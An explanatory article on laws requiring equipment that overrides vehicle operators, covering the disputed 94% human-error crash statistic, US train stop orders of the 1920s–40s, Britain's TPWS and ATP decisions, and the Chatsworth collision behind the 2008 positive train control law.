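# Laws that require machines to override human operators, from positive train control to automatic emergency braking

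## What an override mandate is, and how human error is counted

Most vehicle safety law leaves the operator in charge. It requires working brakes and lights, makes drivers pass a test, and punishes them if they drive badly. A smaller group of laws requires equipment that sometimes acts in the operator's place, or against what the operator is doing. American railways must run much of their main-line traffic under positive train control, which brakes a train before it passes the point it has permission to reach. Every new car sold in the United States must have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. A 2024 federal rule requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, though the government has since proposed delaying the deadline to 2031. Europe, Japan and the world's aviation authorities have their own rules on this kind of equipment.

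An override mandate is a law that requires equipment which acts on a vehicle's controls without, or against, the operator's command. A car overrides its driver when, for example, it brakes by itself for a stopped van while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. A warning system, such as the chime that sounds when a driver sets off without a seat belt, only alerts the operator and leaves the action to them. An interlock keeps a machine from starting or moving until some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open, and most cars with an automatic gearbox will not leave "park" until the driver presses the brake pedal.

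Real products often combine these (many cars sound an alarm first and brake a second later), but the distinction matters because their mistakes have different consequences. A needless warning annoys the driver, while a faulty interlock can strand someone in a car park. A false activation, meaning an intervention when there was no real danger, can cause a crash if the car brakes hard with another close behind.

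Override mandates differ in what triggers the machine, what it may do, and whether people can overrule it or switch it off. A train that brakes because it is about to pass a red signal is responding to information the railway already has, while a car that brakes for a pedestrian is responding to an estimate from a camera or radar, and some of those estimates will be wrong. The permitted response can range from cutting engine power to full braking. Whether the operator can overrule the machine in the moment, say by steering or pressing harder on the accelerator, is separate from whether anyone can switch it off. A driver who overrules an intervention is judging the danger in front of the car, while one who disables the system from a menu has usually made that choice long before any danger appeared, and it may last for the whole journey or permanently. Rules on artificial intelligence usually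 require the reverse, that people be able to override the machine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output or stop it. After an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in its Annex I.

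### Two routes to a rule, and the price of a life

The US Congress usually leaves the technical requirements for safety devices to agencies: the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for trains and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for road vehicles. NHTSA's main instrument is the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), a rule that every new vehicle of a given class must meet. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from companies and the public, then issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

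Congress can pass a statute that orders an agency to write a rule, often by a set date, as it did for positive train control. The agency can also start a rule itself, using powers that Congress gave it long ago. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes what looks like an example, the Trump administration's work on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

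When a mandate comes through statute, much of the dispute is over how much discretion Congress leaves the agency. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, a House bill would have had the aviation regulator draft a rule on aircraft locator technology. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wanted the bill to require a specific kind, a receiver that picks up the positions of other aircraft. AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* reported that she also objected to exemptions for business jets and small planes in some airspace, while the bill's sponsors said it effectively addressed the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends rules but cannot make them, so such lobbying is a large part of how its recommendations become law.

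An agency acting on its own has to show that a rule is worth its cost. Congress can order a rule whether or not it is worth its cost, as it did with positive train control. Either way, the Department of Transportation, which contains both the FRA and NHTSA, requires an economic analysis for every rule it proposes or issues, not only the expensive ones, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analysis*.

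The Department of Transportation puts costs and deaths on the same scale by using the value of a statistical life, the sum it assigns to preventing one expected death. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets this at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects growth in both prices and real incomes. The figure represents what people would together pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

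Here is an invented example. Suppose a braking device adds $40 to the cost of a car and carmakers sell 15 million cars a year. One year's cars then cost $600 million more. Suppose also that, over their working lives, those cars would otherwise be in crashes of the relevant type that kill 400 people, and that the device prevents 15% of these deaths. That is 60 lives, which the department would value at $852 million, so the rule passes. If the device prevents only 10%, the benefit falls to 40 lives and $568 million, and the rule fails. (A real analysis would add injuries, property damage and much else, and would discount benefits that arrive years later.)

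A modest change in one estimate can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The estimated benefits depend on how many crashes are caused by something the device could have corrected, and for road vehicles that has usually meant counting driver errors.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

To show that drivers are the hazard, people most often quote a figure of 94% from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page statistical summary. Researchers had assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, and to the vehicle and the environment (ice, glare, a blocked view) in about 2% each. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

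The crashes date from 2005 to 2007. Congress had authorised the first nationally representative survey of what happens just before a crash, and NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes its design. The agency sampled in four stages, first areas of the country, then intervals of the day, then days of the week, then crashes. In each block of time, a researcher monitored police and ambulance radio and drove to one crash after another until one qualified. To qualify, a crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, emergency medical services had to have been dispatched, and at least one of the first three vehicles involved had to be a light passenger vehicle that needed towing. The researcher also had to arrive while the police were still there, so drivers could describe events before they had time to rethink them.

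The survey included 5,471 usable crashes. NHTSA weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the sample represented about 2.19 million crashes nationally, or roughly 400 for every crash investigated. The survey was careful for its kind, with at least 600 pieces of data per crash.

The survey treated a crash as a chain of events. The critical event, near the end of the chain, is what made the collision imminent, such as a car leaving the edge of the road. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned one per crash. Because a driver is steering and braking until the moment of impact, researchers who pick one reason from the end of the chain will attribute nearly every crash to the driver.

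In 2008, NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault, and said that the choice of a single reason "can be subjective in nature". The 2015 summary has a similar warning in italics. The margin of 2.2 points covers only sampling error, not the possibility that another researcher would have coded the same crash differently.

The survey also recorded "associated factors", conditions likely to raise the odds of a crash. About 16% of the vehicles had at least one factor related to the road, mostly wet or slick surfaces, and about 7% had something wrong with the vehicle. The headline split reflects very little of this. In one case, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres (1/32 of an inch) spun on a wet highway as its driver accelerated to pass a minivan. The survey recorded the critical reason as a driver decision error, "too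 fast for conditions".

Vehicle faults are probably the most undercounted cause. NHTSA acknowledged in 2015 that researchers had made no detailed inspections and had mostly relied on what they could see from outside, so they could easily have missed a fault in the engine or the electronics. People have still used the 2% figure as if it were a finding about mechanical failure. A Maine resident who supported a bill in the state legislature cited the numbers as evidence that drivers cause 94% of accidents, then argued that no data showed that vehicle inspections make roads safer.

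### The argument over the number

The Department of Transportation did much to spread the misreading. While Elaine Chao was secretary, from 2017 to 2021, the department and state agencies recast the finding as 94% of serious crashes happening "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA's website carried a version of this claim in a section on the safety potential of such vehicles.

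That sentence wrongly describes the last event in the causal chain as the cause of the crash, and crashes that needed a tow truck as serious. Some were serious, but NHTSA estimated that 48% of the drivers were uninjured and 0.8% died. The sample also excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving are more common, so it isn't clear whether a survey of fatal crashes would have produced a higher or lower number.

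Safety groups had complained about the statistic for years. In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that its wording was "dangerous" and relieved everyone else, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility for safety. NHTSA replied that it would revise the page, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, and removed the figure within days. In an interview for Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy said that automated-vehicle companies had seized on the statistic to claim that their cars would fix the problem. She still thought road users bore some of the responsibility, but not 94% of it.

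The statistic on human error in car crashes is an estimate from a real survey, but the survey cannot support the claim attached to it. Some critics went too far, including Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong*, which reported that the statistic was "made up".

Homendy thinks an investigation should start with operator error. In her *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (2026), on the accident near Washington, she called human error in complex systems a consequence rather than a cause. This view leaves room for override devices. A notice that NASA (2023) published for one of her lectures calls it a misperception that technology can "engineer-out" human error, but in the 2026 speech she recalled that the NTSB called for collision avoidance systems in all civil aircraft after a midair collision in 1969. She also recalled the board's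 finding that the builder of SpaceShipTwo, a spacecraft that broke up on a test flight in 2014, had failed to guard against the possibility that a single human error could be catastrophic. If people will always make mistakes, a well-designed system might include a device that catches those mistakes. But Homendy objects to stopping there and forgetting the road, the vehicle and the regulator.

### One crash, three explanations

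One of the survey's cases shows how much the recorded cause of a crash depends on how far back the investigator traces events. At dusk, in rush-hour traffic, a 25-year-old man was leaving a freeway in a 2006 Ford Focus when his phone rang with an unusual sound. He answered, told the caller he would ring back, and then looked at the phone to work out why it had made that noise. A tractor-trailer ahead had stopped for the queue at the bottom of the ramp, and he drove into the back of it.

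NHTSA recorded the critical reason as a driver recognition error, specifically internal distraction. This fairly describes the last few seconds before the crash. NHTSA also listed nine other factors for the Ford, including fatigue, congestion, medication that slowed the driver's reactions, and that he had never driven this car on this road before.

A highway engineer could point first to the ramp's design. The speed limit on the road was 60 mph, the advisory speed on the ramp was 20, and rush-hour traffic was backed up behind stop signs at the bottom. On a layout like that, a lapse of attention will sooner or later cause a crash. A longer ramp or a warning of queues ahead might have spared this driver too.

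An advocate of automatic braking would focus on the car. In 2006 hardly any car on sale could brake by itself for a stopped trailer, and one that did might have prevented this crash or made it less severe. The survey had no good way to record the lack of automatic braking as a factor, because its vehicle categories cover only parts that fail or wear out, such as tyres, brakes and steering.

All of these accounts fit the same facts, but they point to different remedies. To choose a remedy, a lawmaker needs to know what each would cost and how many crashes it would prevent, and the 94% figure includes neither.

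### What the figure can support

In most crashes that disable a car, a person did the wrong thing, or failed to do the right thing, shortly before the impact. Equipment that acts in the final seconds could help in many of these crashes, whatever led to the error. A breakdown by type of error is more useful, because each device addresses only some types. Of the critical reasons that researchers assigned to drivers, about 41% were recognition errors such as distraction or failing to look, about 33% were decision errors such as driving too fast for a curve, and about 11% were errors of execution such as overcorrecting. Automatic emergency braking does little for a driver who has overcorrected, and stability control doesn't help one who is looking at a phone on a straight, dry road.

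The survey can also be used to set a rough upper limit on the share of crashes a particular device could prevent. In about 17% of crashes, the critical event was another vehicle ahead in the same lane, either stopped or moving in the same direction. Automatic braking for the vehicle in front is most obviously suited to these crashes. This share is large but far below 94%, and no device will prevent every crash in its category.

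The figure also cannot show that a machine would have done better. The survey sampled only crashes, so it has no record of the far more numerous occasions when a driver saw the danger and avoided it, and it includes no machine drivers. Comparing the two requires crash rates for both over the same kind of driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared those rates for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using Waymo's driverless cars. They read the company's incident reports, judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared the rate per mile with that of police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, and 91% lower for running into the back of another vehicle. Those numbers apply to one company's fully driverless cars. Evaluating a device that takes over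 from a human driver for a second or two requires comparing otherwise similar vehicles with and without it.

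## Earlier automatic train stops in the United States and Britain

Railways divide busy lines into sections called blocks, and a signal at the entrance to each block shows red while another train is inside. An automatic train stop links that signal to the brakes in case the driver misses or ignores it. In 1922, the United States ordered railroads to fit such devices on some main lines. Britain made a similar law for its whole main-line network in 1999, four years after turning down a better system.

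### The American orders of 1922 and 1924

In 1906 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads, to investigate signals and automatic train control. The Commission studied the devices for 14 years. The Transportation Act of 1920 then gave it the power to require them wherever it found them necessary in the public interest, according to the history in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Communications and Train Control* (1994).

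The Commission supported its first order by citing 26,297 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1906 and 1921, in which 4,326 people died. Many of these probably happened on lines with no signals for a train stop to enforce. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), printed in the trade journal Railway Signaling, gave a narrower, more relevant count. Between January 1911 and March 1922, the Commission had investigated 80 collisions on lines with automatic signals in which an engineer (train driver) had failed to notice or obey one. Those collisions killed 416 people.

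On 13 June 1922 the Commission ordered 49 railroads, all with annual revenues of at least $25 million, to install automatic train stops or train control. Each had until 1 January 1925 to equip one passenger division, the stretch of line that a passenger locomotive worked before another took over, often 100 miles or more. A second order, on 14 January 1924, required 47 of the 49 to equip another division and added 45 smaller railroads. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* (1924) reported that the two orders together covered 94 of the country's 194 Class I railroads (those with revenues above $1 million).

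The expansion lasted six months. The Commission excused three of the added railroads, then in July 1924 suspended the order for the other 42. That left the original 49 railroads with 96 divisions to equip. Many said they could not afford the work, and some won exemptions. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, a few saw enough value in the devices to install them across their whole systems, but most did only what the orders required.

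The cost depended heavily on the design. The Rock Island railroad had equipped 165 miles of double track and 102 locomotives for $235,789, or about $1,400 a mile, not counting the signals it already had. Many other railroads preferred a newer and more complicated design, for which estimates ran as high as $4,500 a mile for single track. The Commission thought simpler devices would be enough for most of them.

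### How the devices worked, and the acknowledging lever

A train stop had to send information from the track to a moving locomotive. On the Rock Island, ramps beside the rails touched a part on the passing locomotive. Other railroads preferred magnetic induction, which needs no contact and so avoids the shock of hitting a ramp at speed. Intermittent versions passed on the signal's state only at fixed points, while continuous versions sent it through the track all the time, so an engineer learned at once when the line ahead had cleared.

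The law allowed either a train stop, which applied the brakes until the train had halted, or train control, which checked the train's speed and applied the brakes if the engineer did not slow down as the signals required. Train control did not intervene below about 20 mph, on the theory that an engineer watching for obstructions could stop a train moving that slowly in time.

The Commission wanted equipment that would, as far as possible, still stop the train if a part broke or the power failed. This design makes dangerous failures less likely but needless stops more likely. On a 54-mile branch of the Pennsylvania Railroad, the signal engineer reported very few failures that wrongly showed a clear line, but 368 failures of other kinds in nine months, which he thought could be fixed.

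The 1922 order did not let the engineer prevent an automatic train stop from applying the brakes. In July 1924 the Commission began to allow this. An alert engineer could keep the brakes from coming on by operating an acknowledging lever at a restrictive signal, and he then remained in control. If he did nothing, the train stopped.

Railroads and employee representatives wanted the lever because automatic braking could be dangerous on a long freight train, particularly on a steep grade, where controlling the train took great skill. A train might also stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, where the engineer would have to climb down to reset the device. Hand signals and written orders could override the fixed signals, and a machine that responded only to fixed signals would act incorrectly in those cases.

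Commissioner John Esch and two colleagues dissented. Esch argued that the lever "nullifies the essential purpose of the automatic device", because it let an engineer pass a stop signal on his own judgement, and many collisions happened that way. Commissioner Frank McManamy replied that engineers rarely disobeyed signals they had seen and understood. They usually missed the signal because of distraction, illness, smoke or fog, he said, and an engineer who had missed it would not operate the lever. He added that one railroad had used train stops with a lever since 1914 without any accident attributed to it.

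McManamy was probably right about which error was more common, though one railroad's experience over a decade is weak evidence about rare collisions. Both men paid less attention to engineers who operated the lever out of habit without understanding what the signal meant. Some railroad officials conceded at the hearing that the lever might lead to carelessness, but wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it.

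### Why the Commission stopped in 1928

By 1928 the railroads had a better argument against train control than being unable to afford it. Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928) reports that witness after witness argued that further spending would save more lives elsewhere. Train accidents had killed 10 passengers in 1927, while accidents at road crossings had killed 2,371 people. The Louisville & Nashville calculated that it could install 1.55 miles of automatic signals for the price of one mile of train stop. The railroads' representatives also told the Commission that they had spent $323.7 million of new capital on safety since 1920, of which only $22.4 million went on train control under the two orders.

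The case for putting signals first was strong. McManamy had pointed out in 1924 that of the 172 collisions the Commission investigated over three years, 103 were on lines without block signals and only 34 of the 172 came from failing to observe a signal. Some of the other testimony was weaker. A vice-president of the New Haven railroad said it had no record of train control preventing an accident, but there would be little to record when train control stopped a train in time. The figure of 10 deaths was also the lowest ever, 69 below the year before. Because a single collision can kill dozens of people, one year with few deaths is a poor guide to the risk.

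On 27 November 1928 the Commission decided not to order any more train control for the time being. *The Year 1928 in Retrospect and the Outlook for 1929*, in Railway Signaling, interpreted this to mean that the Commission thought its earlier orders had succeeded in forcing the technology to develop. The railroads still had to improve protection where they needed it, but could choose how. Nearly two decades later, train stops and train control covered about 14,100 miles, or roughly 6%, of the track that carried passenger trains.

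### Naperville and the 79 mph limit

On 25 April 1946, two passenger trains of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad both left Chicago at 12:35 p.m. and were soon running west on the same track. The first made an unscheduled stop at Naperville, Illinois, because a brakeman had seen something fly out from under it. About two minutes later, the second ran into the back of it at 45 mph or more, killing 45 people.

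According to the Commission's accident report, which therrboomer (2010) posted in full to a railway mailing list, the second train passed a yellow signal 6,581 feet before the point of collision and a red one 934 feet before it. The weather was clear, and the yellow signal was visible from at least 5,000 feet away. In tests, a similar train that braked at the yellow signal from 85 mph stopped 33 feet short of the red. The locomotive had a safety pedal that would apply the brakes if the engineer collapsed. The engineer survived, but his injuries kept him from making a statement before the investigation ended, so the Commission could not establish why he had not braked in time.

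The Commission concluded that an adequate train stop or train control system would have averted the accident. This is more convincing for train control. Members of the crew felt the brakes come on lightly about halfway between the two signals, so someone in the cab was probably awake by then. If the engineer had acknowledged the yellow signal and then braked too gently, a simple train stop would have left him to it until he reached the red, and the Commission's braking tests suggest that 934 feet would have been slightly too short. (The trains themselves also made the collision deadlier. Practically all the deaths were in two cars, and one of them was a lightweight dining car with a frame weaker than the industry's standard.)

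The Commission opened an inquiry into fast trains 25 days after the crash and issued its order on 17 June 1947. Lines with passenger trains running at 60 mph or more, or freight trains at 50 mph or more, had to have block signals or a manual equivalent. Where any train ran at 80 mph or more, the railroad also had to install a train stop, train control or continuous cab signals. *Signaling Order Issued by ICC* (1947) gives the Commission's count of the additional track this last requirement would cover, about 27,000 miles, which was nearly twice the mileage that already had train stops or train control. The deadlines ran from the end of 1948 to the end of 1952.

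Cab signals warn the crew by repeating the signal inside the cab and sounding an alarm when it becomes more restrictive. In its Naperville report, the Commission had found that a train stop would have prevented the accident and that cab signals might have, but the order accepted either.

The Commission openly stated that a railroad could make the order inapplicable by running its trains more slowly. *I.C.C. Holds Signal Hearing* reported that at least 28 railroads asked for relief. Many could avoid the requirement by adopting a slower timetable. Slowing from a steady 80 mph to 79 adds less than a minute over 100 miles, while installing the cheaper kind of train control over that distance would have cost $40,000 to $70,000, plus at least $2,000 for each locomotive. The choice was harder where trains ran at 90 mph or more, since slowing to 79 adds more than nine minutes per 100 miles. Even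 so, 79 mph became the usual top speed for passenger trains on American lines without the extra equipment.

The speed cap did very little to reduce the danger that had prompted the order. The train at Naperville had been travelling at about 80 mph. Passing the same signals at 79 mph would have been hardly any safer, and a train could legally run at that speed without a train stop.

By 1954 more than 17,000 miles of American railroad had train stops, train control or cab signals. Railroads then began asking to remove this equipment as they installed centralised traffic control, which lets a dispatcher set signals and switches from one machine. More than 7,000 miles of the older equipment went out of use. The 80 mph threshold remained in federal rules, and most slower lines had no automatic braking until Congress passed the positive train control law in 2008.

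### Britain turns down full protection

British trains had long carried the Automatic Warning System, a device similar to the American train stop with its lever. It sounded a horn in the cab as a train approached a signal at caution or danger, and braked the train if the driver did not press a button. On a busy line, a driver might cancel the horn many times in a shift, and could do so for a red signal without noticing that it was red.

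The more ambitious alternative was automatic train protection (ATP). It continuously compares the train's speed with a safe speed calculated from the distance to the next stop signal or speed restriction, and brakes if the driver goes too fast. The Clapham Junction crash of 12 December 1988, which killed 35 people, helped make the case for ATP, although ATP would not have prevented it. A wiring fault had left a signal showing a clear line when there was a train ahead, and ATP would have relied on the same faulty signalling. A collision at Purley in March 1989, after a driver passed a red signal, was better evidence of the need for ATP. Anthony Hidden's inquiry into Clapham welcomed British Rail's commitment to fit ATP on much of its network, but was concerned about how long this would take.

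British Rail tried two versions of automatic train protection (ATP), on the Chiltern and Great Western lines, and reported on their costs and benefits in July 1994. On 30 March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted advice not to extend ATP across the network. He said in a written answer, published in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, that the accidents ATP could prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The safety regulator had advised him that other investments would probably save more lives for the money, which was much the same argument American railroads had made in 1928.

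Mawhinney also mentioned a cheaper project, an addition to the warning system that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast. This became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks from British Rail, estimated that TPWS would prevent around 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at around 20% of the cost of ATP. If ATP had prevented nearly all of these accidents, TPWS would cost less than a third as much per accident prevented and, on average, per death prevented.

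Two crashes followed, one before the new law and one after it. On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver had been packing his bag. Railway Gazette (1999) reported that the express had both the warning system and one of the pilot ATP systems, but neither was switched on. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* notes that ATP would have prevented the crash had it been in use. The best available equipment had not helped because the operator could still run the train with it switched off.

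Ministers made *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* on 30 July 1999 and laid them before Parliament on 10 August. The regulations were to take effect on 30 January 2000, with a deadline of 1 January 2004 for installing train protection. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Ministers had therefore decided to require TPWS after the Southall crash but before the one at Ladbroke Grove.

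After the Ladbroke Grove crash, ministers had to defend choosing TPWS, the cheaper system. Sir David Davies reviewed the choice and recommended going ahead with TPWS at 12,000 signals and speed restrictions, according to Railway Gazette. Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, who led the inquiries into the two crashes, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. Their report of 29 March 2001 called for a law requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceeded 160 km/h (100 mph), according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. They did not want to extend British Rail's ageing version of ATP, because European rules were about to require newer systems on many lines. They accepted TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years.

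*Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history from the rail regulator, describes the 1999 regulations as carrying out this advice, though the regulations came first. It also says that TPWS has outlasted its intended life and will remain in use for many more years.

### How TPWS works, and where it fails

TPWS uses pairs of wire loops between the rails, which transmit to a receiver under the train only when the signal is red. The first loop arms the receiver and the second triggers it. The pair at the signal itself, called the train stop, has its two loops together, so a train that passes the red signal brakes whatever its speed.

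The speed trap is further back, with its loops some distance apart. The first loop starts a timer of about one second on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the time is up, it is going too fast to stop at the signal and the brakes come on. For example, with loops 20 metres apart and a timer of exactly one second, the trap would catch any train going faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. Unlike the warning system, TPWS has no button the driver can press to keep the brakes from coming on.

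A standard TPWS installation can stop a train before it reaches the point of danger from speeds up to about 75 mph. Above that speed the brakes still come on, but the train may run too far. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed. Even if the brakes act instantly, a train that slows by 1.2 metres per second every second needs about 470 metres to stop from 75 mph and about 830 metres from 100 mph. Railtrack's solution for faster lines was an extra speed trap further from the signal, which raises the limit to about 100 mph. Unlike ATP, TPWS does not supervise a train between its loops.

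Many signals have no loops. *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*, a guide on a website about British signalling, explains that the criteria for choosing which signals get them are mainly meant to prevent head-on and side-on collisions. This suits junctions, where trains cross each other's paths, but a signal on plain track behind a stationary train, as at Naperville, may be unprotected.

The railways finished fitting TPWS in 2004. In 2002 the industry estimated that it would remove more than 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent, as a minister reported in Hansard (2002). Railtrack's forecast, also made before the system was complete, was lower at 65%, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing because ATP also guards against speeding.

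TPWS is only the legal minimum. The regulations require ATP wherever it is "reasonably practicable", and the Office of Rail and Road's *Train Protection Systems* (2024) explains that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the ordinary American test of whether benefits exceed costs. However, the railway companies make that judgement first, and only a court can settle it.

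The regulations also deal with the problem at Southall. A company may not run a train without a train protection system in service, although it has a defence if the equipment develops a fault. In that case the Office of Rail and Road expects the company to take precautions, such as lowering the train's speed, and to keep it running only for as long as it takes to finish the journey or reach a depot.

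Drivers can override TPWS when they have permission to pass a red signal, for example because the signal has failed. After TPWS has applied the brakes, the driver can press a button to acknowledge it and release the brakes after about a minute. The rules require the driver to call the signaller before moving again, but the equipment cannot detect whether the driver has done so. Some drivers have assumed that the brakes came on by mistake, reset the system and continued past the red signal without permission.

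## The Chatsworth collision and the 2008 positive train control law

Passenger trains could run at up to 79 mph through Chatsworth, on the north-western edge of Los Angeles. That was just under the 1947 threshold for extra equipment, and the line had no train stop, train control or cab signals. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal there and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) on about 70,000 miles of American track.

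Both houses of Congress had already passed their own train control requirements before the Chatsworth crash, which is usually credited with producing the law. The crash certainly sped up the law's passage and may have broadened it. The FRA had resisted a mandate for years because it expected the costs to far exceed the safety benefits. After the law passed, the agency estimated the ratio of costs to benefits at about 20 to 1.

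### The collision

Metrolink train 111, a locomotive and three passenger cars, left Los Angeles Union Station at 3:34 p.m. with the engineer alone in the cab. Later that afternoon, a Union Pacific freight train was approaching it on the same single track. The dispatcher had set a switch at Topanga, a junction about a mile beyond Chatsworth station, so that the freight train would turn into a siding and let the commuter train past. With the switch in that position, the commuter train's signal could only be red.

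The engineer had already passed two signals that meant he should prepare to stop. At 4:17 he passed a flashing yellow and called it out over the radio, as the rules required. Less than a minute later he passed a steady yellow, and the recordings contain no call for it. After a 57-second stop at Chatsworth, he had to stay below 40 mph until he could see that the next signal was clear, but he reached 54 mph.

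Investigators matched the locomotive's recorder, the signal logs and the phone company's records to a single clock. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010) gives this sequence:

- **About 4:21:** the engineer's phone received a text message from a railway enthusiast he had been writing to all afternoon.
- **4:21:46:** he began to brake lightly.
- **4:21:56:** he passed the red signal at 44 mph.
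- **4:22:01:** the phone network logged his reply, which was about where two trains usually met.
- **4:22:02:** the train ran through the switch.
- **4:22:23:** the trains collided, each travelling at more than 40 mph.

The commuter train's engineer released the brakes four seconds after passing the signal, so he was probably slowing for a 40 mph curve rather than the red light. The bend kept each crew from seeing the other train until the two were about 540 feet apart, four or five seconds before impact. The freight crew applied their emergency brakes, but the commuter engineer did not move his controls in the last 21 seconds. The commuter locomotive went about 52 feet into the first passenger car. The engineer was among the dead, and more than 100 people were injured.

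Four people at the station, including the train's conductor, said that the signal had been green. When investigators returned at the same time of day, some could hardly see a red light at Topanga from the platform and others could not see it at all, though everyone could easily see a green one. The signal logs, circuit tests and damage to the switch all indicated that the light had been red, and a camera on the freight locomotive confirmed that the logs were accurate.

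The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the engineer's failure to observe and respond to the red signal because he was texting. It listed the lack of positive train control as a contributing factor, and concluded that a working system would have stopped the train before the signal. A device that braked only at the signal would have acted too late to keep the train off the switch, because the switch was 377 feet past the signal and a train braking at 1.2 metres per second squared needs about 530 feet to stop from 44 mph.

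Rules and supervision had not stopped this engineer from using his phone. His employer banned phones in the cab of a moving train, and managers had spoken to him twice about his, most recently about a month before the crash. On the day of the crash, he sent 21 text messages and received 21 while responsible for a train. One manager testified that it was extremely difficult to catch an engineer using a phone when he was alone in a locked cab. The NTSB had asked the FRA in 2003 to regulate phone use by train crews, and the FRA had replied that the railroads' own rules were enough. Less than a month after Chatsworth, the FRA issued an emergency order restricting phones.

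### The NTSB's campaign, from Darien to the Most Wanted list

By 2008 the NTSB had been asking for automatic train control for 38 years. *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind, 2009), the FRA's economic analysis of its rule, traces these requests to a head-on collision between two Penn Central trains near Darien, Connecticut, on 20 August 1969, which killed four people and injured 45. In 1970 the board responded by asking the FRA to study whether it could require automatic control at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains.

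After a commuter train and a freight train collided in 1986, injuring 153 people, the board went further and asked for standards requiring such equipment. It put the idea on its first Most Wanted list of safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there until the law passed. In 1997, after a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed eight commuter passengers, it asked the FRA to require the equipment on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger railroads. In 2002, a freight train passed a stop signal at Placentia, California, and hit a Metrolink train, killing two people.

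The board based its argument on individual accidents. *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney 2016) reports that the board told the FRA in 1987 that automatic control could have prevented most of the 50 major train collisions it had investigated since 1967. In 2005 one of the board's officials counted 38 preventable accidents in six years. These figures are good evidence that the equipment would address a recurring error, but much weaker evidence for a mandate, because the board did not add up the deaths and injuries it expected to prevent, and weighing them against the cost was not its job.

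### Why the FRA would not require it

The FRA answered the 1997 recommendation in a 1998 letter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. It wrote that the technology was expensive, and that passenger railroads could not make their trains much safer unless the freight companies that shared or owned the track invested too. It also warned that a heavy burden on passenger railroads could lead to service cuts and push travellers into less safe forms of transport, which in practice mostly means cars.

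The agency had reported to Congress in 1994 that the costs would far exceed the safety benefits, and its advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers reached the same conclusion in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, the committee estimated that equipping the largest freight railroads would cost $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years and that preventing accidents would save about $500 million to $850 million.

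In 2003 Congress asked for a new study that included savings to railroads and their customers. The resulting report, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004), again found that the safety benefits alone would not cover the system's cost. In 2005 the FRA finalised performance standards for railroads that chose to install such a system, but it still did not require any railroad to install one.

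Railroads were slow to adopt positive train control voluntarily. The large railroads spent about a decade developing advanced train control, then dropped it in 1993 with little public explanation. By 2004 Amtrak had working systems on some of its faster lines, while the freight railroads were still running trials.

### What Congress had passed before the crash

The House passed a rail safety bill by 377 votes to 38 on 17 October 2007, eleven months before the Chatsworth collision. It required Class I railroads, by then the seven largest freight companies, to install positive train control by the end of 2014. The Secretary of Transportation could extend the deadline by up to two years.

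The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the crash. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have required railroads whose safety performance the department judged inadequate to submit plans that included positive train control by the end of 2018. Neither version set a penalty for missing the train control deadline.

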